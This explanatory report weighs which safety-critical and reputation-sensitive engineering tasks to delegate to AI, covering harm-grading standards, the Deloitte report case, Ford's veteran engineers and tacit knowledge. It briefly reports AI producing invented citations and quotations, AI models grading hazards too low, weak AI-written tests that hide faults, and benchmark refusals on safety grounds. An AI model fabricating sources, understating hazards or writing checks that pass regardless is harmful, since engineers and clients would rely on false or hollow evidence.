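# Deciding which safety-critical engineering work to give to AI and which to keep with experienced engineers

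## What it means to delegate safety-critical engineering work

Safety-critical work is engineering work in which an uncaught error could injure or kill people, such as writing the software that controls a car's brakes. Engineers have long used calculators, compilers and simulation programs for such work. They now also hand parts of it to AI systems, which can write software, model components or draft safety analyses. On every project, a chief engineer therefore has to decide which tasks an AI may do and who answers for the result.

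It is easier to settle who is responsible for delegated work than to decide which tasks to delegate. An AI system holds no licence and cannot be taken to court, so responsibility stays with the people and companies that use its work. Often it also rests with one engineer who gives the sign-off, a named person's formal acceptance of responsibility for a piece of work.

Work is reputation-sensitive if one visible error could make customers, regulators or the public lose trust in an organisation. A bank's software update that stops its cash machines for a weekend could lose customers' trust without injuring anyone. A brake fault can both injure people and damage the manufacturer's reputation. "Safety-critical" and "reputation-sensitive" describe the work rather than the product, so writing an airliner's brochure is not safety-critical, but building the spreadsheet that a technician uses to convert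 its bolt torques is.

Delegation means giving a task to an AI system and using its output without having a person redo the work. An engineer has delegated a calculation if she reads the AI's version, finds it sensible and files it, but not if she asks a chatbot for ideas and then does the calculation herself.

Engineering teams increasingly delegate this work to agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions, such as editing files and running commands, towards a goal. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026), a paper on engineering curricula, adds that an agent returns candidate results for human review, but whether anyone will review them is part of the chief engineer's decision. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) says engineers should write down what the software may do and how closely people oversee it, as they would any other requirement. Agents can also pass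 work to other agents, one of the arrangements that *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists, so a team may have delegated to more systems than it realises.

### The stages of a project, and how errors travel

Take automatic emergency braking, the function that stops a car when its driver does not. A project to build it goes through roughly these stages:

- Hazard analysis produces a list of the ways the function could hurt people, with a rating for each.
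- Requirements state what the system must do about each hazard, such as braking within so many milliseconds.
- Design settles which sensors and computers the car will have, and what happens when one of them fails.
- Implementation produces the thing itself, here mostly code.
- Verification produces evidence, from tests, analysis and review, that the code meets the requirements.
- Release produces a decision, with a name under it, that the evidence is good enough.
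- Operation produces cars on the road, and with them repair records and complaints.
- Investigation of failures produces an explanation of what went wrong and, with luck, a new line in the next project's hazard analysis.

Each stage mostly takes the previous one's output as given. For example, the hazard analysis might leave out the case in which the car mistakes a steel bridge for an obstacle and brakes hard with a lorry close behind. No requirement then forbids this, and no designer guards against it. The programmers implement the requirements faithfully. The testers write their tests from the same requirements, so every test passes, and the hazard may go unnoticed until it occurs on the road.

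Errors in the hazard analysis are also unusually hard to see, because nobody can look up the right answers. In the car industry, the analysis produces ratings of severity, exposure and controllability, a safety goal for each hazard, and an estimate of how long the car can tolerate a fault before harm follows. *SAFARI* (2026), a test of AI models on real industrial cases, covers all of these. Other methods look for harm caused by bad interactions between parts that each work correctly. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to a robot used in breast imaging. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) shows that the correct rating can depend on where a system is used. If a humanoid robot's arm moves unexpectedly, the fault is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia. Siddique adds that nobody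 can verify before deployment that the list of hazards is complete.

*AI as Consumer and Participant* (Ji, 2026) shows with numbers how an early error carries into a later requirement. An example model in the specification of SysML v2, a language for describing engineered systems, requires a vehicle to stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. The model includes no reason for the 10 metres. Ji asked an AI to derive a requirement for the brake system from this requirement. Stopping from speed *v* in distance *d* takes a deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, which here is 38.6 m/s², or about 3.9 times gravity. This is more than any tyre can achieve on any road. The AI wrote the impossible figure into the brake requirement, but also flagged it as impossible.

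That was a good answer, but the AI drew the objection from its training because the engineering record held nothing to support or refute the figure. Ji worries that another tool or prompt would produce a different answer from the same file. A program that only compared the brake requirement with its parent requirement would have found that they agreed. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) makes the general point that an automatic compliance check can run correctly on wrong values from earlier steps and establish nothing about the physical structure.

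### Four modes of work

A team can do the same task in four ways. An example task, from Tan's test case, is writing the program that generates a 3D model of part of a wing spar, the beam that runs along the inside of an aircraft's wing.

In the first mode, an engineer may ask an AI for advice but writes the program themselves, using ordinary design software. In the second, the AI writes the program, and an engineer examines it and accepts, corrects or rejects it.

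In the third mode, AI does the work and automatic checks determine whether it is accepted. Tan ran the task this way. An AI wrote the program, and other software ran 23 checks on the resulting geometry. The program passed them all on the first attempt and went into the structural analysis. If it had failed, the work would have gone to a fallback chosen in advance. In the fourth mode, AI does the work and the program goes straight into the analysis unchecked.

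Tan's own scheme is finer than this. It separates AI advice from AI drafts, and it separates checks that give a definite yes or no from gates that have a measured error rate. It also keeps established tools, such as the program that computes stresses, where an AI would add nothing. It has no category for AI working alone. AI output becomes part of the engineering only through a check or a person, because a generator, however capable, does not supply the evidence that its output is acceptable.

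Practitioners seem to agree. For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) interviewed ten senior experts at four companies that make software for machines and devices. The experts thought AI could not yet work autonomously in safety-critical settings. They were judging older models than today's, but Tan's reason does not depend on which model is used.

The fourth mode still belongs on the list because it suits plenty of harmless work and because teams can drift into it. An engineer who approves forty AI drafts in an afternoon without reading them has moved from the second mode to the fourth, but the paperwork looks the same. Tan concedes that, for human acceptance in general, a recorded approval shows that someone had the authority to approve the work but not whether the work was right.

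A single job often needs more than one mode. Tan divided the spar analysis into 17 units of work and assigned each separately. The 23 checks covered only the geometry, so a person had to judge separately whether the shape made sense as engineering. The later stress computation divided the part into small elements, and an engineer can trust the result of such a computation only if it stops changing as the elements shrink. For some criteria there was too little evidence of this, so those criteria went to an engineer for judgement even though the computed stresses were comfortably low.

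### AI in the product and AI in the engineering

This report is about using AI to do engineering work, such as helping to write the code for a car's conventional brake controller. Engineers can read, test and analyse that code as they would a colleague's, and it does not keep learning once it is in the car. AI can also be part of the product, as when a neural network in the car picks out pedestrians in a camera image. Nobody wrote the rules the network uses, so engineers have to ask whether its training examples covered fog, wheelchairs and whatever else it will encounter. Tan notes that aviation guidance on AI mostly addresses AI in the product, covering AI applications and their machine-learning components.

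Ji thinks the distinction should reassure regulated industries. They already accept tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, provided that qualified people verify the output within an approved process, and Ji sees an AI that helps to write the engineering record as one more such tool. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) is more cautious about AI tools for hazard analysis, treating them as safety-relevant systems in their own right. Its researchers therefore built one and ran a hazard analysis on it. The hazards included unlogged calls to the AI and reports emailed before validation errors were resolved.

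Ji's argument seems right wherever engineers can actually verify the tool's output, as they often can with code. Verification is much weaker for a hazard analysis, because no reviewer can confirm that the list of hazards is complete, and a gap in it can pass straight into the product. The comparison with older tools also fails on archiving. A participant told Sun and Staron that a team can archive a compiler from ten years ago but not a language model, which matters when someone has to reconstruct how a part was developed.

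### Why capability does not settle the decision

By late 2026 agents can operate much of the software that engineers use. Neural Concept's *MCP Bridge* (2026) connects agents to commercial programs for drawing parts, dividing them into elements and computing stresses. The engineering contractors MAIRE and Fluor are developing AI tools that check piping diagrams for compliance and review 3D designs, according to Chakraborty's *Octave advances AI workflows with engineering partners* (2026). JuliaHub, a maker of modelling software, gave an agent the requirements for an electric forklift and had it supervise a team of other agents through to verification. The company plans to reveal the outcome on December 16, according to its *Can an AI Agent Design and Verify a Real Engineering System?* (2026). On very hard professional tasks the best models still fail more often than they succeed. *Evaluating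 Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 19.3%, by GPT-6.2 Astra, on 206 tasks in fields that include chip, hardware and software design, though refusals on safety grounds lowered some scores. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

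Such scores don't by themselves settle whether to delegate work to AI, because success varies widely by task and an AI's errors cause harm only if checks fail to catch them. OpenAI's estimated success rates for its own agents range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for one kind of coding, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

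If an AI gets one task wrong one time in five, and automatic tests miss one in a thousand of those errors, one output in 5,000 goes out wrong. If the same AI gets a second task wrong only one time in a hundred, but no later check would reveal the mistake, one output in 100 goes out wrong. That is fifty times as many, even though the AI is far better at the second task. If the undetected error is a misaligned label in the first task and a missing hazard in the second, the gap in expected harm is even larger.

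Engineers make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with the process that the AI would replace. Tan works this out for recurring tasks, on the assumption that whatever the check rejects goes to a fallback that performs as well as the old process would have. The improvement in the share of correct results is then at least:

share of AI output admitted × (old error rate − errors the check misses − errors the specification misses)

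The last term covers output that meets the written specification but fails the real requirement. If the check admits 80% of the output, the old error rate is 5%, and the other two terms are losses of 1% and 2%, the improvement is at least 1.6 percentage points. However, the old error rate must be measured on the cases the check admits, and those may be the easy ones. If engineers get only 2% of them wrong, the bracket becomes negative and the formula no longer guarantees an improvement.

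The AI's overall error rate does not appear in the formula and affects the result only indirectly. If the AI performs poorly, less of its output is admitted, and more of its errors may get past an imperfect check. But a team could know the error rate exactly and still not know whether delegation was safe. The formula also counts all wrong results equally, so the team has to assess separately how much harm each could cause.

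### The questions to ask, in order

The first question in the procedure is about harm because harm determines how much evidence the later answers need. In that question, an undetected error means one that passes every check and reaches the product or live system.

1. How much harm could an undetected error in this task do, and what integrity level (the grade by which safety standards set the rigour of development) follows from that?
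2. What do experienced engineers contribute to this task that the AI would not?
3. How often does the AI get this particular task right?
4. Which of its errors would tests, proofs or simulation catch?
5. Which of the remaining errors would a human reviewer catch, and who will sign for the result?
6. Which parts of the task do standards, regulators and professional rules leave to people?
7. How much time does the team save after it subtracts the time spent instructing the AI, checking its output and repairing it?

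## Grading the harm a mistake could do

Engineers have graded harm for decades, and each industry's safety standard sets out a method. These methods grade products, such as a brake controller or a valve that shuts off a gas line. The product's grade is the place to start, but someone deciding what to delegate needs a grade for the task, which may be much lower and is occasionally higher.

### How the car industry grades a fault

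ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who follow it suppose that a function has failed in a particular driving situation, and they rate the result on three scales:

- Severity is the injury that could follow, from S0 (none) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal).
- Exposure is how often cars are in that situation, from E0 (practically never) to E4 (almost every drive). A situation that most drivers meet a few times a year is E2.
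- Controllability is how readily the driver, or someone else at risk, could avoid the harm. At C1 at least 99% of people usually could, at C2 at least 90%, and at C3 fewer than 90%. C0 is for faults that people can generally handle.

Exposure is easy to misread. It does not measure how often the function fails, because the engineers have already assumed that it has failed.

The standard combines the three ratings in a table. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut, which is to add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A respectively. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, gives no integrity level. The standard's tables mark these cases QM, for quality management, which means the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough.

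Becker, Arthur and Brewer applied the method to an ordinary car's brakes for the US road safety regulator in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (2018). They drew up 201 driving situations and used them to grade nine hazards. In one situation, a driver brakes hard in heavy traffic at 40 to 100 km/h, and the brake system loses control of the car's forward motion. The crash could kill (S3), drivers are often in such traffic (E4), and the car would be difficult or impossible to control (C3). The total is 10, so the hazard gets a D.

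Now suppose the same car's oil-change reminder appears a month late. Nobody gets hurt, so severity is S0, and a zero on any one factor rules out an integrity level, however many cars have the fault. Severity would be higher if the reminder were the driver's only warning of worn brake pads. Other faults fall in between. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists the loss of brake lights as level B and the failure of the rear lights on both sides as level A.

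A hazard that could kill can still get a low level. Becker and colleagues also considered a car that turns unexpectedly while its driver brakes heavily to avoid something at over 100 km/h. The crash could again kill and the car would again be hard to control, but drivers seldom make such manoeuvres (E2), so the total is only 8 and the level is B. That rating assumes that the steering still works, so the same hazard could get a higher level in an analysis of the steering system.

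The level determines how much work the developers must do. The 2011 edition of the standard recommends tests that deliberately inject faults at every level, but highly recommends them only at D. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) estimates that moving a borderline case from D to C halves the development effort, so companies have a reason to argue for C.

### Aviation and industry

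Aircraft makers grade software under a standard called DO-178C, whose levels depend on how bad a failure would be for the aircraft and the people in it. The allowed failure rates below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The last column, from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, gives the number of objectives developers must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Allowed rate per flight hour | Objectives |
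|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor: discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | no limit | 0 |

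The letter grades for aircraft software run in the opposite order from those for cars, with Level A the strictest for aircraft software and the least strict for cars. This matters to suppliers that sell to both industries.

Factories, refineries and railways use IEC 61508 or standards derived from it. It defines four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Some safety functions act only in an emergency, like the valve on the gas line. At SIL 1, such a function may fail at most one time in ten when needed. Each higher level divides that limit by ten, so at SIL 4 it is one time in 10,000. For functions that work continuously, the limit falls from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at SIL 1 to one in 100 million hours at SIL 4.

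These targets are expressed as failures per hour of use or per emergency, so they can't be compared directly with an AI's error rate, which is the number of wrong outputs per attempt. One wrong line of code might cause a failure on every flight, or it might never cause one.

Testing alone can't show that software meets the strictest target, since a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical for complex systems. Developers can instead follow a disciplined process, which must be more rigorous the worse the effects could be. Rapita Systems counts 33 of level A's 71 objectives as requiring independence, which in verification means that whoever checks the work did not produce it. A high level therefore mostly requires evidence of how people did the work, and a team that delegates some of that work to an AI still has to produce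 the evidence.

### From the product's grade to the task's

The brake controller is a level D product, and its most critical requirements inherit that level. If the team also graded every task D, it would treat tidying code comments with the same caution as the hazard analysis. It would then delegate almost nothing to AI or, more likely, stop taking the grade seriously.

A better way to grade a task is to suppose that its output is wrong and nobody on the team notices, then ask how far the error would spread, how soon it would show, and whether anyone could undo it.

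In *What should you actually ask an AI agent to do?*, Aliffi proposes a similar test for engineers who give agents access to live software systems. Before delegating a task, they should assess its "blast radius", its reversibility, its ambiguity and how easily they can observe what happens. The higher the stakes, the stronger the justification they need for delegating. Ambiguity seems to fit least well here, because an unclear instruction makes an error more likely rather than more harmful. But Aliffi's emphasis on access is useful, because an agent can do damage through anything it can change. The grade therefore has to cover the agent's permissions as well as the file it was supposed to produce.

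The first of three example tasks for the same brake controller is a build script, the program that turns the engineers' source code into the file they load onto the controller. A mistake in the script affects the whole product, but it usually shows within minutes because the build stops or the controller won't start. An engineer then corrects the script and runs it again. The mistake is more dangerous if the script finishes normally but uses an old version of a source file. The team can guard against this by having a separate program compare the list of files used with the list intended. With that check in place, the build script gets a low harm grade even though the product is level D.

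The second task is a unit test, which checks one small piece of code. Suppose the code limits brake pressure, and an AI writes a test that confirms only that the code returns a number. The test passes even when the number is ten times too high. It does no harm until somebody makes a mistake in the code, perhaps two years later, and then it hides the mistake. Measures of how much code the tests run won't reveal the problem, because this test runs every line.

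In aviation, an equipment fault that behaves like this, staying hidden until something else goes wrong, is called a latent failure. The FAA requires aircraft makers to eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical, and it sets additional criteria where just two failures, one of them possibly hidden, could cause a catastrophe. It makes sense to treat a weak test in the same way and grade it by what else would catch the mistake it hides. If a later test on a real vehicle measures the brake pressure, the grade can be lower. If the unit test is the only check on that limit, the grade should stay close to that of the code.

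The third task is the hazard analysis. Becker and colleagues used two methods to find hazards and merged the results, which made missing one less likely but still possible. They derived eight safety goals from the nine hazards they found, then used the goals to derive 198 requirements for the brake system and possible test scenarios for each goal. A hazard they missed might therefore never have been tested for, like the steel bridge in the emergency braking example. The error may first show up in a crash, after which the company can recall the cars and change the design but cannot undo the injuries.

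The three tasks should therefore get very different grades, even though the product is level D in all three cases. A task can also need a higher grade than its product. The service reminder has no integrity level, but an agent working on it might edit a code library that the brake controller also uses.

A simple way to grade the harm is to start with the integrity level of the most critical function that the output can affect. The team then lowers the grade only if it can name what would reveal an error before release and show that someone could still correct it. Under this rule, the build script's grade falls a long way and the hazard analysis stays at D. The rule is simpler than scoring spread, delay and reversibility from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. Multiplying them would also be a mistake because, as Krisper points out, such scores only show order, like places in a race, so their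 product has no meaning.

### Reputation: the Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system behind its penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. The final report was dated 4 July 2025. On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had found. The report cited two books as the work of the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had written neither. It gave a real article the wrong title and used it to support a design principle, although the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Fortune (2025) reported that it also included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

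The department's letters show that it had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to help analyse computer code, the technically demanding part of the job. Deloitte had also used AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and it accepted that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department complained that Deloitte had not disclosed this when it apologised, and asked it to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000, a little over a fifth of the contract's original value of about A$440,000.

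Errors in the citations damaged the credibility of the whole report, even though a grade based on difficulty would have put formatting them at the bottom. The department wrote of a risk to its own reputation as well as Deloitte's. The client did not learn of the errors for seven weeks. Deloitte corrected the text in September but could not undo the news coverage. A few minutes with a library catalogue would have exposed the invented books, so this was a task to delegate only with a check on every reference.

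The same questions therefore work for reputation-sensitive work, but reputational harm differs from physical harm in several ways. A false footnote damages a firm's reputation only if somebody outside the firm finds it, so the firm can protect its reputation by concealing the error. A hazard left out of an analysis can kill someone even if nobody discovers the omission, and concealing the hazard can make the harm worse. A team that graded both kinds of harm on one scale could end up rewarding people for concealing errors.

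Reputational harm may also be out of proportion to the error. Deloitte maintained that its corrections left the findings and recommendations unchanged. Even if that is right, the invented sources gave readers a reason to doubt the pages they could not check. The firm's later conduct also matters, as the department's complaint about disclosure suggests, whereas an apology cannot undo an injury in a crash. Integrity levels do not cover reputational harm. ISO 26262 rates damage unrelated to safety as S0, so a fault that could bankrupt the manufacturer may get no integrity level.

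Injury and damage to reputation also differ ethically, because a firm may risk its own reputation but has no right to risk the safety of the people in the car or in the car behind. A team should therefore grade each task separately for injury and for reputation, and never let a low risk of embarrassment offset a risk of injury.

### Whether the grades are too subjective to use

These ratings depend on people's judgement, and experts disagree about them more than the tables suggest. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, put twelve automotive safety practitioners into three groups and asked each group to grade the same event, a slow driverless pod running into a pedestrian or cyclist. One group gave it integrity level A, another B and the third C. When the researchers shuffled the members and asked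 again, two groups gave it C and the third said it needed no integrity level.

Written rules helped only a little. The researchers gave the groups tables for severity and controllability, but in the next round the three groups still gave three different levels. In the last round they all gave an A to a second event, the pod braking for no reason, though one group had rated its severity differently from the others. They still disagreed about the collision. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they thought the answer obvious, yet the exposure ratings for the collision varied more than those for severity or controllability. The experiment shows that experts can differ by three levels on a simple case, but with only twelve people and two events, it can't show how often they disagree in general.

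The definitions cause some of the trouble. Krisper asks where a situation that occurs six times a year belongs, since E2 means a few times a year and E3 means once a month or more. Engineers can also measure exposure by how often a situation arises or by how long it lasts, and the choice can change the rating. Becker and colleagues had a similar problem with controllability, where one step changes the result by a whole level. For a car that accelerates by itself, one analyst rated a motorway-speed situation C2 and another rated it C3. The published grade carries a note that they never agreed.

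Standards deal with disagreement between raters mainly by erring on the side of caution. Engineers give a hazard the highest level it reaches in any driving situation, so one mild example cannot lower it. Under ISO 26262, they also classify each hazard conservatively, and *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) argues that the variation between raters is a further reason for pessimism. Another remedy is worked examples. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) provides a method and sample results for systems that control a car's motion. Khastgir and colleagues thought an earlier edition gave too little guidance, because it had a table for severity but nothing on exposure or controllability.

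Training the graders and having a senior engineer settle disagreements probably help as well. For *SAFARI*, the test of AI models on industrial hazard cases, pairs of safety engineers reviewed 3,000 cases after practising on the definitions. They agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the rest. That is far better agreement than in the pod experiment, but the engineers were reviewing cases that earlier experts had already graded, which is easier than grading from scratch.

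Krisper would rather replace such scales with real quantities. In Krisper's example, one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. A US military risk table ranks the second as worse, although the first leaks 52.5 pounds a week. Where a team has data, it should do the arithmetic. But as Krisper concedes, calculation can't make up for overlooking something important. The FAA uses numbers but generally won't accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophe is extremely improbable, because the inputs are too uncertain.

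Disagreement over grades is a less serious problem when deciding what to delegate, because the team mostly needs to put its tasks in order. People who argue over whether a hazard is C or D can still agree that the hazard analysis matters more than the build script. Larger disagreements deserve attention because they often mean that two people have imagined different situations. Khastgir and colleagues thought it impractical for carmakers to have a second team repeat every hazard analysis. Having two engineers grade a list of tasks separately takes much less work. They can then compare their answers and keep the higher grade until one persuades the other. Neither engineer should have a deadline that depends on the result.

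An AI can suggest situations that the engineers have missed, but it should not decide the grade. *SAFARI* tested nine models, which are older than today's best, and found that they often graded hazards too low. Given a few solved examples, they assigned no integrity level to 14.9% of the cases that experts had graded A, B or C. When also asked to write out their reasoning, they assigned no level to 41.0%. A hazard that wrongly gets no level is exempt from the standard's extra requirements, including those that might have exposed the mistake.

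## What experienced engineers know that AI tools lack

After grading a task, a team has to find out what its experienced engineers contribute to it. This is hard to see while they are still there, because much of their contribution is preventing faults before they happen. Ford learned what its experienced engineers contributed partly by losing them.

### Ford's "gray beards"

Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, told reporters in June 2026 that the company had relied more and more on automated systems for quality control and was disappointed with the results. Charles Poon, the vice president for vehicle hardware engineering, said managers had mistakenly assumed that introducing AI and giving it Ford's design requirements would produce good cars, according to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. Poon said that an AI tool is only as good as the information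 it learns from, and that Ford had paid too little attention to engineers who had worked through many product cycles.

Ford wanted the tools to improve quality and reduce warranty costs and recalls, according to Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans*. In their published remarks, neither executive named a tool that had failed or a defect it had missed. "AI" here could mean anything from a recent language model to an older program that compares a drawing with a list of rules.

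Over three years Ford added about 350 veterans, whom it calls "gray beards". Many were former employees, and others came from suppliers. Headlines described Ford as "rehiring" all 350, but *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* (Rosenholtz) includes a later company statement that refers to "internal promotions or new talent". Ford's press release (2026) put the number at roughly 300.

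The veterans have no daily production duties. They run mandatory weekly design reviews, where they look for ways a part could fail before its design reaches a factory. They have also reprogrammed AI tools and improved how Ford collects data for those tools. Some mentor younger engineers.

Ford still uses plenty of AI. One system uses ordinary smartphones on the assembly line to check things like hose and electrical connections, and alerts the operator when something looks wrong. The system has more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). Ford also runs more than 100,000 AI-powered tests on its vehicle software, and engineers can repeat them all after a late change.

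This looks like a sensible division of work, whether or not Ford planned it that way. The camera checks whether a hose is connected. Someone has already decided that the connection matters, and the operator can confirm the result by looking. In a design review, engineers have to think of the ways a part might fail before anyone has built it, and there is no list of right answers.

### Why the veterans had left

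Poon said that many experienced people had left Ford before anyone could pass their knowledge on to the AI systems. He was vague about why they left, according to *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026). They may have retired, found other jobs or lost theirs in cuts unrelated to AI. Ford's reported remarks don't support the claim, made in *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026) and elsewhere, that the company sacked these engineers and gave their jobs to AI.

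For a team deciding what to delegate, whether an engineer's knowledge is recorded before they leave matters more than why they leave. If nobody has recorded it, a retirement does the same damage as a redundancy.

### How much the case proves

Ford announced all this after ranking first among mainstream brands in JD Power's annual survey of new-car quality, up from tenth the year before. JD Power (2026) surveyed 78,514 people about their first 90 days with a new vehicle and added repair data from dealers. Ford had 152 problems per 100 vehicles, 41 fewer than the year before, while the industry as a whole improved by 17.

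That is a large gain, but "problems" in this survey include anything that annoys a buyer, and a brake fault that develops after five winters would not appear. Cupholders contributed more to the industry's improvement than any other item. Ford improved most in infotainment (screens, sound and phone connections), probably more because of its new software testing than because of veteran hardware engineers.

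Recalls are a better measure of safety, and Ford's look much worse. *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs* (Kalmowitz, 2026) cites figures from the road safety regulator, NHTSA, showing that Ford had issued 75 recalls in the United States in 2026 by 24 September, covering 14,037,387 vehicles. In the whole of 2025 it issued 153, a record for any carmaker, but these covered fewer vehicles, 12,958,128. That was about two-fifths of the 31.3 million vehicles and other items that all manufacturers recalled that year, according to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026). Of the vehicles Ford recalled in 2026, nearly 4.4 million had a single software fault that could stop a trailer's lights and brakes from working, according to Bloomberg's *Ford Recalls 4.4 Million Vehicles on Trailer Controller Flaw* (2026).

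Galhotra calls recalls a "lagging indicator", and the lag can be years. About 90% of Ford's recalls in the year to spring 2026 involved 2015–2022 models, which engineers developed between 2013 and 2020, according to the Miami Herald's *Ford recalls in past year outpaced auto industry combined, study says*. The veterans arrived later, so those recalls aren't evidence against their work. The lag also weakens the case against AI. The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an entry in an international log of AI incidents, attributes the recalls to AI in its title. That could be true of most of them only if Ford already depended on these tools when it designed the older cars, and nothing in the executives' reported remarks suggests it did.

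Ford has also been looking harder for faults. A November 2024 settlement with NHTSA required it to re-examine three years of recalls, and it has doubled its safety team. About 40 of its 2025 recalls were repeats to make sure that earlier software fixes had been installed correctly.

Newer cars would be a fairer test of the veterans, and the early signs are mixed. In July Ford recalled 79,579 SUVs from the 2026 and 2027 model years because the driver's seat could recline by itself and trap someone in the back. Ford's engineers traced the fault to a motor from a supplier that the company had begun using in late 2025, according to Carscoops' *Ford Hit 13.5 Million Recalls This Year With A Driver's Seat* (2026). Ford knew of 133 reports and no injuries. A design review should catch a new motor that misreads the seat's position, but one recall proves little about three years of reviews. Karl Brauer,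 an analyst at the car search site iSeeCars, had heard that the latest launches were much better but thought it would take more than five years to know.

Ford made several other changes at the same time. In 2023 it put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one executive. It also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas, brought suppliers in earlier and overhauled its software testing. In its press release, Ford credits all of these changes along with the veterans, and doesn't mention any failure of AI. Nobody outside Ford can work out how much each change contributed, and perhaps Ford can't either.

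The managers' diagnosis is still useful because they had watched the tools at work. They concluded that design requirements alone had left out something the veterans knew. The two executives had just won an award, which gave them a motive to praise their staff, but they also admitted to a misjudgment of their own.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't fully put into words. Engineers often use it more loosely, for anything that experienced colleagues know and the files don't contain. Some of this is memory of old failures. Suppose a brake hose on a prototype rubbed against a bracket during winter testing and began to leak. A mechanic stopped the leak by moving a clip, and nobody filed a report because the car had not gone on sale. An engineer who was there will check hose clearances in her later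 work, but an AI that searches the company's failure reports will find no record of the leak.

Engineers also remember why a design is the way it is. A bracket may be thicker than the stress calculation requires because the extra metal stops a vibration at motorway speed, or because workers at one plant lift the whole assembly by it. An AI told to save weight would make the bracket thinner, and it would still pass the stress calculation. Somebody who knows the reason for the extra metal can also judge whether it still applies. Sometimes it doesn't, and the extra steel is an unnecessary cost. Automotive software is full of similar unwritten assumptions.

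Experienced engineers' most valuable knowledge may be a sense of which requirements are wrong. The AI in Ji's example could flag the 10-metre stopping distance because it is physically impossible. A requirement that is possible but wrong is much harder to spot. Suppose a new car will be sold in Norway, but its specification calls for brake valve tests only down to −10 °C because someone copied the figure from a car sold only in warm countries. The specification is consistent and every test will pass, but an experienced engineer may recognise the figure and remember where it came from.

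A more capable model would help less with this than one might expect, because today's best models already know more general engineering than any single engineer. They lack local knowledge, and they cannot recover by reasoning what nobody wrote down. But an AI with access to warranty claims, repair records and old emails might find patterns that no engineer has time to look for. Much of what people call tacit knowledge is merely unrecorded, and a company can record it, as Ford has been trying to do.

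Experience is not a guarantee either. Experienced engineers also worked on the 2015–2022 Fords. Veterans can also keep following rules when the reasons for them no longer apply, such as distrusting one type of connector because of a supplier that closed in 2012. So a team should test what its veterans contribute to a task rather than infer it from their years of service.

A team can find out what an experienced engineer knows that the AI lacks by having the engineer correct a batch of AI output on the task. For each correction, the team asks what the engineer knew that the AI didn't, and whether any file contains it. If a file does, the AI should have been given that file. If the engineer can state the reason for the correction, someone should write it down as a requirement or a check. For some corrections, the engineer will only be able to say that the output looked wrong. If those corrections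 usually turn out to be right, the task still needs that engineer, but it probably doesn't if most of the corrections are matters of taste.

### How much expertise an AI's user needs

Someone has to instruct the AI even on delegated work, and a team may wonder whether that person must be an experienced engineer. The largest body of evidence comes from AI-assisted programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026.

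Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked it to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. The rating applied to the task, not the person's career. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counted as a beginner, and an accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert without knowing how to code.

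A session counted as a "verified success" if a model classified it as successful and detected at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code that matched the request. Novices achieved this in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level and above. These rates come from comparing sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, by users in the same broad type of occupation.

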